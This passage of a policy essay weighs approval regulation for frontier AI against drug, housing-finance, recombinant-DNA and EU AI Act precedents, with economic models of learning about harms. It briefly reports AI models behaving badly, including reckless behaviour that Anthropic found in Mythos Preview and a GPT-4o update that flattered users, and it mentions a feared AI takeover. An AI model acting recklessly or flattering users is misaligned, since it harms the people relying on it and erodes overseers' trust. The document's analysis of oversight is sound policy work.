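Critics of approval are right that a list of tests is a poor way to find an unlisted harm. But in the cases of VIGOR and Mythos Preview, people studying a product closely saw something important that they had not set out to find, or had expected on a much smaller scale. Both cases count against the view of some critics that testing before release is close to useless against unknown harms.

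The drug evidence gives approval some support, because a regulator with a veto can require a large, long trial with a comparison group, which few companies would run voluntarily before they had any sales. The AI cases are weaker evidence that a veto is needed. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though no regulator could have blocked its release. OpenAI had the same freedom a year earlier and released an update that some of its own testers had doubts about. Two decisions are too few to show which is typical, but they do show how much currently depends on who is deciding.

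Proposals for a broad duty to search for risks get somewhat more support. Anthropic found the reckless behavior by monitoring the model in use, and restricted the model even though its own policy did not require it to. A supervisor could require every large developer to monitor internal use in this way and investigate whatever turned up. But this evidence comes from a company that chose to look and published what it found, and a company that looked only because the law required it to might find much less.

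The evidence on private inspectors is thin. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, but Anthropic learned about the worst behavior from its employees' daily use. An outside inspector would have needed access to the company's internal records to see that use. AISI discovered something unexpected and published it, even though its own test had put bystanders at risk. But AISI is a public body with no fees from developers to lose, and it can't approve or ban a model.

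Vioxx weakens the argument for relying mainly on lawsuits. Patients could have sued Merck the whole time the drug was on sale, yet Merck kept selling it for about four years after VIGOR. The argument for resilience is stronger, because drugs and AI models both keep producing surprises after release, however carefully people test them. The repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their software are an example of the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the partners could start early because Anthropic had found the danger before releasing the model.

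## What delay costs and what it teaches

A six-month approval process deprives the public of six months of whatever good the model would have done, but it gives the agency six months to learn about the model. As the thalidomide case showed, though, a regulator learns nothing by waiting unless somebody tests the product or watches people use it. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether people learn of the danger from tests or from use.

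Economists have modeled this choice mathematically, some for drugs and some for AI. They reach different answers mainly because they assume different things about learning. None of them knows how dangerous AI is, but their models help show which facts matter most.

### Strictness when refusal also costs lives

By convention, a drug trial should give a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines whether that limit makes sense for every disease. A stricter limit also blocks more good drugs, which hurts dying patients far more than patients with a mild illness.

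An earlier version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows how the calculation works. It measures harm per patient on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug costs 0.07, the average severity of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. Refusing a drug that works costs as much as the disease itself, given existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. If q is the chance that the drug works, judging by the trial, R is the cost of refusing a good drug and S is the cost of approving a useless one, the agency should approve when

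q × R > (1 − q) × S, or q > S / (R + S).

That means approving any pancreatic cancer drug with more than a 9% chance of working, but a prostate cancer drug only if its chance is above 58%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo then looked for the trial that would do the least total harm, assuming that half of the drugs tested work. These are some of their results:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
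|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the 2.5% standard is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones.

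The best trials for deadly diseases are also smaller, because each extra patient delays the drug for everyone outside the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate that a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does the public about 4% as much harm as refusing a good drug.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only one in five did, the best limit for the same pancreatic cancer trial would fall from about 28% to 14%. In practice, the FDA still gives the conventional error rate a central place. Its guidance on Bayesian trials first proposes calibrating the trial to the rate of false positives, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog.

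An AI agency could borrow the principle that strictness should depend on how much people lose by going without a product. It could demand more from a model that is slightly better than its predecessor than from one that would let hospitals repair dangerous flaws in their software. It could not borrow the numbers, because nobody has an equivalent of the 0.07 for frontier models, and an average would not include a harm that nobody has named. The calculation also assumes that approval is final. If the agency could learn more after release and change its decision, the best standard might be different.

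### Why slow adoption might be best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) allows for learning about risks over time. In its model, each sector of the economy, such as banking or education, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed students' learning.

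Each quiet year makes a disaster look less likely. If a real disaster would reveal itself at a rate of λ per year, then after t quiet years

odds of disaster = starting odds × e^(−λt).

A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

The safest sectors therefore switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

In one example, a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what the technology produces. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

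In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. The model assumes that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead. But when the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large is a reason to wait longer.

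Companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use by sector, or banning it for a time in the most dangerous sectors. They prove that some ban of this kind would improve on unregulated adoption, although the government would need a rough idea of which sectors were dangerous.

This supports an approval agency less than it might seem to. Using their numbers, six quiet months would reduce the chance of a disaster only from 20% to 19.6%, and ten quiet years would reduce it to 13%. If we learn about the risk by waiting, a six-month review is far too short to learn much. The theory better supports keeping AI out of a few sensitive uses for many years. The 40 and 60 years also depend on the new technology starting out no better than the old one, so that society loses nothing at first by waiting.

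Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the warning arrives equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for emotional dependence, which nobody will observe until a model has users.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. He calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's theory "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology.

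His version has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of B per period, with a chance p that it also causes harm of H per period, where H is greater than B. If nobody can learn anything, the government should allow AI only if p is below B/H. But suppose that one period of full use reveals the harm for certain, and that the government can then withdraw the technology. If v is the weight it gives to the second period compared with the first, allowing AI is worthwhile when

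B − pH + v(1 − p)B > 0, or p < (1 + v)B / (H + vB).

(Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.)

With invented values of 1 for B, 4 for H and 0.9 for v, the government should refuse AI if the chance of harm is above 25% and it cannot learn from early use. If it can learn, the limit rises to 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, allowing AI has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period but shows the government whether AI is safe. The second period has an expected gain of 0.63 because the government continues only if AI has proved safe.

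The answer changes if people who adopt AI can't go back. Releasing it to a share x of the population then reveals the harm with probability x, but only the remaining 1 − x can still benefit from the warning. The value of the information is proportional to

x(1 − x)

which is highest when half the population has the technology. With the same invented values, the best share for the first period is about 69% if the chance of harm is 20%, and 42% if it is 28%. At 30% the government should not release AI at all, although it should have released it to everyone when release was reversible.

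Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. "Optimistic" here means that AI's expected benefit is initially greater than its expected harm.

| How people learn | If release can be reversed | If it can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Release faster | Release more slowly if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Release more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

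Gans thinks laboratory learning works well when a product behaves the same way outside, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It is harder when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a test might show that a chatbot makes students less motivated but miss the new ways of learning that develop after a few years of use. In his June 2024 column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended small experiments to find harms while the damage could still be limited, instead of a pause in AI development.

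The weak point in Gans's argument is the assumption that full use always reveals the harm. Years of widespread use did little to expose the heart risk from Vioxx, because a heart attack looks the same whatever caused it. A company that releases a chatbot without recording what happens to its heaviest users won't learn much about dependence either. The argument supports release with careful monitoring, not unrestricted release.

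His theory also has an awkward result for supporters of resilience. Protections such as better cybersecurity reduce the harm from a bad release, which also reduces the value of discovering that it was bad. When people learn from use and can reverse a release, a government that has invested heavily in protection has less reason to speed up release in order to learn.

### Combining approval with withdrawal

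A regulator can learn about a product both before and after its release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) divides the product's life into two phases. The company first pays for tests, then either gives up or introduces the product. After release, everyone keeps learning, perhaps at a different speed, and the product is withdrawn if enough bad news accumulates. The government can influence these decisions through approval, compulsory withdrawal and liability.

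They conclude that when a regulator does require approval, the bar should be lenient. This makes sense if the regulator can correct a mistake later, since a lenient decision then gives it a chance to learn and a strict one may end the learning altogether. On liability, they would protect companies from lawsuits over activities that bring large benefits to other people, so as not to discourage them, and use lawsuits to restrain activities that bring small ones. (Gans, in a later paper, finds that liability does better than restrictions before release in many situations.)

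A lenient bar for approval is safe only if withdrawal works. OpenAI could quickly undo its GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. A regulator could therefore reasonably set a higher bar for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model as an online service. The FDA's slow response to Ranbaxy shows that officials may also hesitate to use their powers.

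Withdrawing a product doesn't always reverse the harm. When Merck stopped selling Vioxx, that didn't undo the heart attacks patients had already had while taking it. Switching off an AI companion chatbot may even distress the people who depend on it most. How much a withdrawal helps depends on how much of the damage is still preventable when somebody notices the problem.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities, such as mergers, that reveal their effects only after they begin and are costly to undo. They work out when the regulator should promise not to revisit its decision. Such a promise could give companies the confidence to invest, but it would be reckless for a frontier model, because the regulator would give up its power to act just as the first real evidence of the model's effects arrived.

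### When the developer knows more than the regulator

These theories mostly assume that the regulator can see what people have learned. In practice the developer sees the evidence first, and if it wants to go further than the regulator would, it has little reason to report bad news truthfully. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for rules that work even when the regulator does not know how the developer is learning. They judge each rule by how well it would do under the kind of learning that is worst for the regulator, and choose the rule that does best.

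The best rule can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on how much the developer may experiment. The tax has little effect on when the developer decides to stop. If the evidence is bad enough that the developer wants to give up, the regulator would want it to stop too, so the regulator does not need to see that evidence. The hard limit stops a developer that stays optimistic too long.

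A rough equivalent for AI would be a cap on how many people could use a new model during its first months. Officials could enforce the cap without understanding the model, which is an advantage when the risks are unclear. But someone would still have to decide how high to set the cap and when to lift it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these ideas interact. A model yields benefits of 10 a year and has a 2% chance of a hidden harm that would cost 600. The expected harm is

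0.02 × 600 = 12.

Assume that the harm does all its damage within the year even if the release is six months late.

| Policy | Calculation | Value over one year |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupervised release | 10 − 12 | −2 |
| Six-month approval process that finds the harm one time in ten | 5 − 0.9 × 12 | about −5.8 |
| Release with monitoring that stops the harm after a tenth of the damage | 10 − 0.1 × 12 | about 8.8 |
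| Release with monitoring, but nothing can stop the damage | 10 − 12 | −2 |

(The figures are approximate because they ignore the small benefit lost when the agency blocks or withdraws a harmful model.)

The approval process does worst because it loses 5 in benefits to avoid 1.2 in expected harm. Even a perfect six-month review would be worth only about 5. Monitoring would do better than that if it stopped the harm before about 42% of the damage had occurred.

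If nothing can stop the damage, monitoring has no advantage over unsupervised release. An approval process that finds the harm with probability f is then worth

5 − 12(1 − f).

This is better than unsupervised release if f is above 42%, and better than no release if f is above 58%. Between those two figures, the agency does some good, but the public would be better off if nobody released the model.

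The length of the review matters as well as its quality. A one-month review would lose about 0.8 in benefits instead of 5. If it also found the harm one time in ten, it would save 1.2 and so do slightly better than unsupervised release when the damage could not be stopped. With good monitoring already in place, the same review would save only 0.12, which is less than the benefits lost to the delay.

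Monitoring does well in the table because the example assumes it stops the harm after a tenth of the damage. That is plausible for something as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody can know the figure beforehand for a harm that hasn't been named. If monitoring stopped the harm only after 83% of the damage had occurred, the release would be worth nothing.

### What the example leaves out

Nobody could know that the chance of a hidden harm was 2%. If it were 1%, unsupervised release would be worth 4, and if it were 3%, −8. Monitored release would be worth 9.4 or 8.2, and would stay worthwhile until the chance reached about 17%. A regulator that can stop harms early therefore has much less need to know how likely they are. But the size of the harm is also unknown, and stopping it early may not be enough if it is very large. If the hidden harm were 60,000 instead of 600, monitored release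 at a 2% chance would be worth −110, even if it still prevented nine-tenths of the damage. The AI takeover that Hinton fears would be a harm of this kind, and there might be no way to stop the damage at all.

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests preparing for such cases with "speculative pathology". People, perhaps helped by AI, would write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened, much as armies run war games, and ask how much damage each would do. He points out that drug regulation also began with description, since doctors had to describe toxic reactions before anyone could count them. This might add some harms to the regulator's list, but it wouldn't show how likely they are.

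*Lessons shared across models.* In the example, finding the harm protects the users of one model. But several models might share the same fault, especially if their developers used similar methods. If four other models had it, and their developers could fix it in time, a review with a one-in-ten chance of finding it would prevent 6 in expected harm instead of 1.2, which is more than the 5 lost by delaying the first model. Carpenter describes the knowledge gained from testing as a public good. Much of the benefit goes to other people, so a developer has too little reason to pay for it.

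This is an argument for having some public body that collects findings and passes them on, not for approval in particular, since monitoring produces shared lessons too. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator has to know how far a finding about one AI system applies to others, and that this gets harder as systems become more varied. The FDA has an easier job when it pools reports from thousands of patients who took the same molecule.

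*Rival developers who do not wait.* Suppose an American agency holds back a model for six months while a foreign rival releases one that is just as useful and has the same fault. The delay then prevents little of the harm, because the rival's model causes it anyway. The public also loses less than 5 from the delay, since people can use the rival's model in the meantime. The agency might learn something by watching the rival's users. But the American developer could lose customers for good, and it would probably press the agency hard to hurry.

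If the rival's model is safer, the delay looks better, because users lose little by switching and avoid the fault. If the rival's model is more dangerous, holding back the American one could make things worse. Carpenter also says that countries whose requirements are cheaper to meet might attract more laboratories. He thinks international agreement on the rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs, because AI's dangers may spread so easily across borders.

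In the example, the choice of policy is also permanent. Carpenter thinks an early approval system for AI would be easier to reverse than drug regulation, because laboratories, professions and companies have not yet organized themselves around it, though he warns against taking this for granted. If he is right, a country could try requiring approval, learn from the results and drop the requirement if the delays did too much harm.

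## Do regulators change their rules when they learn something new?

Trying an approval system and dropping it if it fails would require a government willing to revise its own rules. People who want to start strictly and people who want to start flexibly are both relying on officials to adjust the rules once they learn how serious a danger is. Regulators have both loosened and tightened rules after learning more, though usually late.

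### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Researchers feared they might accidentally make a germ that resisted antibiotics, produced a toxin or caused cancer, and had almost no data on how likely that was. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, and everyone did. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume under strict precautions.

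The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares the lowest level to a hospital microbiology laboratory. Scientists at the highest level worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that they would probably die outside the laboratory. The NIH based these rules on the assumption that a foreign gene might turn a harmless laboratory strain into a dangerous one.

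Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from infection experts, who knew that the usual laboratory strain, K-12, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not make it a pathogen.

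Even so, the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised to revise them often but had not set a procedure for doing so. It published a new draft in September 1977, held a hearing, published another draft in July 1978 and took part in another hearing. During this time it was also defending itself against two lawsuits. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979.

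NIH added a procedure for changing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Anyone could propose a change, NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and the committee debated it in public and voted before an official decided. After that, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main changes. In January 1980 NIH relaxed containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. But when two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

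NIH could move this quickly partly because it had issued guidelines instead of regulations. Fredrickson insisted on guidelines in part because they are easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Researchers still complied, since they could lose their grants if they didn't. Congress considered at least a dozen bills on the subject but passed none of them. Some would have required licenses or stopped the research until somebody had assessed the risk. If one had passed, scientists might have needed a new act of Congress each time they wanted the rules relaxed. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks, so the committee had new evidence to discuss.

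When fears about laboratory accidents faded in the early 1980s, the committee also agreed to review plans to transfer genes into human patients, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most such experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer, who had both helped to raise the alarm, recommend the same approach for other uncertain hazards.

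This is the best evidence that a strict regulator can relax its rules, but it was an easy case. The scientists subject to the rules wanted them relaxed and had the expertise to argue for it. If the experiments had proved more dangerous than expected, those scientists would have had much less reason to press for a change. The evidence was also about one strain of bacteria that stayed much the same as it accumulated. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next.

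### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise the two companies, and told it to design a stress test. Every quarter, OFHEO would calculate whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and extreme interest rates. The test took almost a decade to develop. When it came into use in 2002, three prominent economists wrote that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

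Both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, rebuilds the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO estimated its formula for defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. It did enter new data about the companies' loans every quarter, which probably made the test look more current than it was. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the formula predicted. When Frame and colleagues updated the formula each quarter, its predicted defaults began to climb in 2005. After they added information such as borrowers' credit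 scores, the test showed a shortage of capital about a year before the companies failed.

The imagined housing slump was also too mild. The law required OFHEO to base the test on the worst losses that some sizable region had already suffered, so the test had the Lucretius problem. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in and around Texas from 1984, falling 11% from their peak, but the actual national fall was 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for this, since hardly anyone foresaw such a fall and a test severe enough for any disaster would be very expensive. But they criticize it for assuming that prices would rise for the first two and a half years of the slump, because that is when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. With the real fall in prices and the better formula, the test would have given a warning at the end of 2006.

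The test also left out future loans. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

OFHEO had reasons for not changing the formula. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation. Changing one would have required formal rulemaking. The companies could plan around the published test, which is the kind of predictability Londoño expects from a formal approval agency. But Frame and colleagues argue that the test became a compliance exercise and left the companies free to take risks that the formula measured poorly.

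The companies were also politically powerful. They spent more than $170 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial 2005 budget barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced. Frame and colleagues infer that staff would have hesitated to make changes that hurt the companies.

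An AI agency could end up in the same position if it published a precise test and the largest developers built their business around it. Hassabis's proposal for secret tests, revised about every three months, would make that less likely. But outsiders would find it harder to judge whether secret tests were any good, whereas OFHEO's openness let economists work out later what had gone wrong.

### The EU AI Act

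The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, with strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have no single intended use, and the proposal had no rules specifically for them.

National governments in the European Union had been discussing general-purpose AI systems for a year before ChatGPT appeared, although people often say that ChatGPT forced the EU to add rules for them. The governments first planned to leave most of these systems out. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a compromise text that would have covered such a system only when someone used it in a high-risk application. The governments then changed direction and adopted a joint position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Council of the EU's *General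 Approach on AI Act* (2022). That position already included some duties for general-purpose systems.

ChatGPT made the subject far more urgent. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, report that the European Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of the new models. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. Negotiators reached an agreement in December after a 36-hour session. The new rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

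The European Union was lucky that the law was still a draft. If it had passed the original version in 2022, it would have had to amend a law it had already passed, as it did in 2026 for other reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. It therefore postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The postponement was a response to these delays, not to any finding that the systems were safer than expected.

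The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The original act required the Commission to keep the list of prohibited uses under review, and the amendment refers to that clause. So a list can grow when the law provides for it. But this kind of harm was already known in 2019, two years before the Commission published its first draft, when DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, caused an outcry.

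### Medical software that keeps changing

The FDA clears most medical devices that contain AI by comparing them with older devices. Under a 1976 law, a company can usually sell a moderate-risk device once it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This is quick and cheap, and it works well when the new device has the same risks as the old one. But each new device can serve as the comparison for the next, so after many small changes a device can be very different from anything the FDA has studied closely. Some AI devices were cleared through chains of comparisons that go back to devices without AI.

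If there is no suitable older device to compare a new one with, a company can use a separate route that Congress created in 1997. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorize the first AI system that screens patients for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Companies could then use that system as a comparison for later ones.

The device rules were also written for products that would change little after the FDA cleared them. A company had to apply again if it made a significant change, which was awkward for companies that wanted to keep retraining their software. In April 2019 the FDA suggested approving certain future changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI in December 2024, more than five and a half years after first suggesting the idea.

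Under this system, the company submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as its accuracy stays above a stated level. The company still has to apply for approval of any change outside the plan.

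This would be a sensible way to handle routine updates to an AI model, and it partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's question about when a modified model needs new approval. It would help less with surprises, as would any test that a company designs for itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, might have fitted such a plan.

### How often planned reviews change anything

American presidents from Jimmy Carter onward have repeatedly told agencies to review their old rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American schemes for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Only five met its definition of "planned adaptation", which required both a commitment to reconsider a rule and an organized effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

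McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the schemes early because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they concerned substantive changes. Six of the excluded schemes were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others, apparently including the federal highway safety agency, did the studies but left the rules alone. The 32 schemes were not a random sample, so five out of 32 is not a general success rate, but it does suggest that a promise to review a rule achieves very little on its own.

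The best of the five concerns air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its standards for the main pollutants every five years, with outside scientists checking its summary of the evidence. For particles in the air, Congress also paid for a ten-year research program timed to inform the reviews. Regulators at first measured all the particles together. When studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, the EPA focused its standard on particles under 10 micrometers across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. But it also missed many of its five-year deadlines and started several reviews only after somebody sued and a court ordered it to.

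McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted this kind of self-correction. Officials worry that it is unfair to enforce a rule they may soon drop, that changing course makes them look weak, and that they lack the resources to redo old work. Companies may prefer a bad rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing. The pressure to adapt generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress. All five schemes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule, so nobody has to say their own rule was wrong.

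An AI law could copy these features, but with a review every year, because five years would be far too long to wait. Congress could fund an independent body to review the list of risks, collect data for the review and publish its conclusions. Congress could then require the regulator to respond by a fixed date. That date would also give researchers a reason to study harms that aren't on the list, because they would know when officials would need the results.

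### Expiry dates and trial runs

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review does, since the law lapses unless they renew it. It would also suit Carpenter's hope that an early approval system could be reversed. But a law can lapse through neglect. In July 2023 the United States lost its security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack because Congress failed to renew them in time, although nobody had shown that the plants no longer needed protection. If an AI law had an expiry date, developers could wait for it to expire, and a few senators could end it by not agreeing to renew it.

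Regulators can also try a rule on a small scale first. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, for a trial of a new way to regulate medical software. The agency would assess how well a company developed and monitored its software, then review that company's products more lightly. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI developers. The FDA ended the trial in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to adopt the approach. A legislature that wants trials therefore has to let the regulator depart from the ordinary rules during them. It also has to interpret the results cautiously, because companies that volunteer for extra scrutiny are probably better run than those that don't.

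### Rules that officials can change themselves

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, two Duke University scholars of what they call adaptive regulation, distinguish between rules that officials revise at their discretion and rules that adjust automatically when some measurement changes. (Wiener also helped to plan a 2016 conference that applied the idea to driverless cars and synthetic biology, among other things, as IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports.)

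An automatic rule for AI might raise the computing threshold each year in line with the largest training runs. Officials wouldn't have to take the blame for the change, and lobbyists couldn't delay it. But somebody has to choose the measurement beforehand, and it may stop being the right one. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, adjusted their required capital automatically, using a formula that had gone out of date.

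The European Union relies on officials to update its threshold for AI models, which doesn't help much if they put off doing so. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it directs the Commission to amend that figure as technology develops (European Commission, *Article 51*). In February 2026, LexisNexis reported that an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one and dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

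American regulators face a further obstacle when they want to reinterpret an old law because technology has changed. From 1984, courts generally had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may still consider the agency's interpretation, but the court said it deserves particular respect when the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has kept to it since.

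If Congress required frontier models to be "safe", and the agency decided five years later that this covered emotional dependence, a developer could argue in court that Congress had meant only weapons and cyberattacks. The court would give the agency's view limited weight. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues favor are therefore riskier in the United States than they were before 2024, because a judge could narrow them when the agency needs to apply them to a new risk.

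The ruling still allows Congress to give an agency discretion if the law does so clearly. The court mentioned words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" as ways to leave an agency some flexibility, though judges will check that the agency stays within its limits. Agencies also keep more leeway over facts than over the meaning of laws. Congress could therefore state in the law that the agency may add any serious harm to its list once it has published evidence that AI models are causing it. A developer could then dispute the evidence about emotional dependence, but it would have a much weaker argument that the agency had no authority to look into it.

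## How regulators act when an unexpected danger appears

Changing a rule usually takes months, but a new danger may leave officials only days to act. They have to judge a warning before anyone has had time to check it, and they can use only the powers they already have. In early 2020, one of those powers hindered efforts to provide tests for a new virus when the United States urgently needed them.

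### February 2020: laboratories waiting for permission

On February 4, 2020, the US health secretary declared that the new coronavirus justified the emergency use of tests that had not gone through full FDA review. The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. But the declaration also tightened the rules for hospital and university laboratories. The FDA normally let them design tests for their own patients without its permission. In the emergency, it expected them to get authorization first.

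The CDC sent kits to state and local laboratories that week, and many laboratories could not get one component to work. The CDC acknowledged the fault on February 12. Meanwhile, a virologist at the University of Washington who had emailed the FDA an application for his own test learned that he also had to mail a printed copy and a disc. On February 24 the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA commissioner to let its members use tests they had made themselves. The FDA changed its policy on February 29. A laboratory certified for complex testing could start testing as soon as it had validated its test, and had 15 business days to send in an application.

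The FDA needed no new law to do this. It could have made the same decision on February 12 and saved 17 days.

Its caution had some basis. It examined 125 applications from laboratories for tests of this kind and found problems with the design or validation of 82. In mid-March it also let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorization. Many of these tests were unreliable, and in early May the agency required applications again. It later conceded that the March policy was flawed.

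This case is better evidence against an approval agency than Ranbaxy or OxyContin, because here the need for permission itself caused the delay. An AI agency could make the same mistake if hospitals under attack needed an unapproved model to repair their software. Congress could let the agency waive its requirements in an emergency, but the antibody tests suggest that the agency should still see the evidence within days.

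### June 2026: two models switched off in an evening

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to have a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so.

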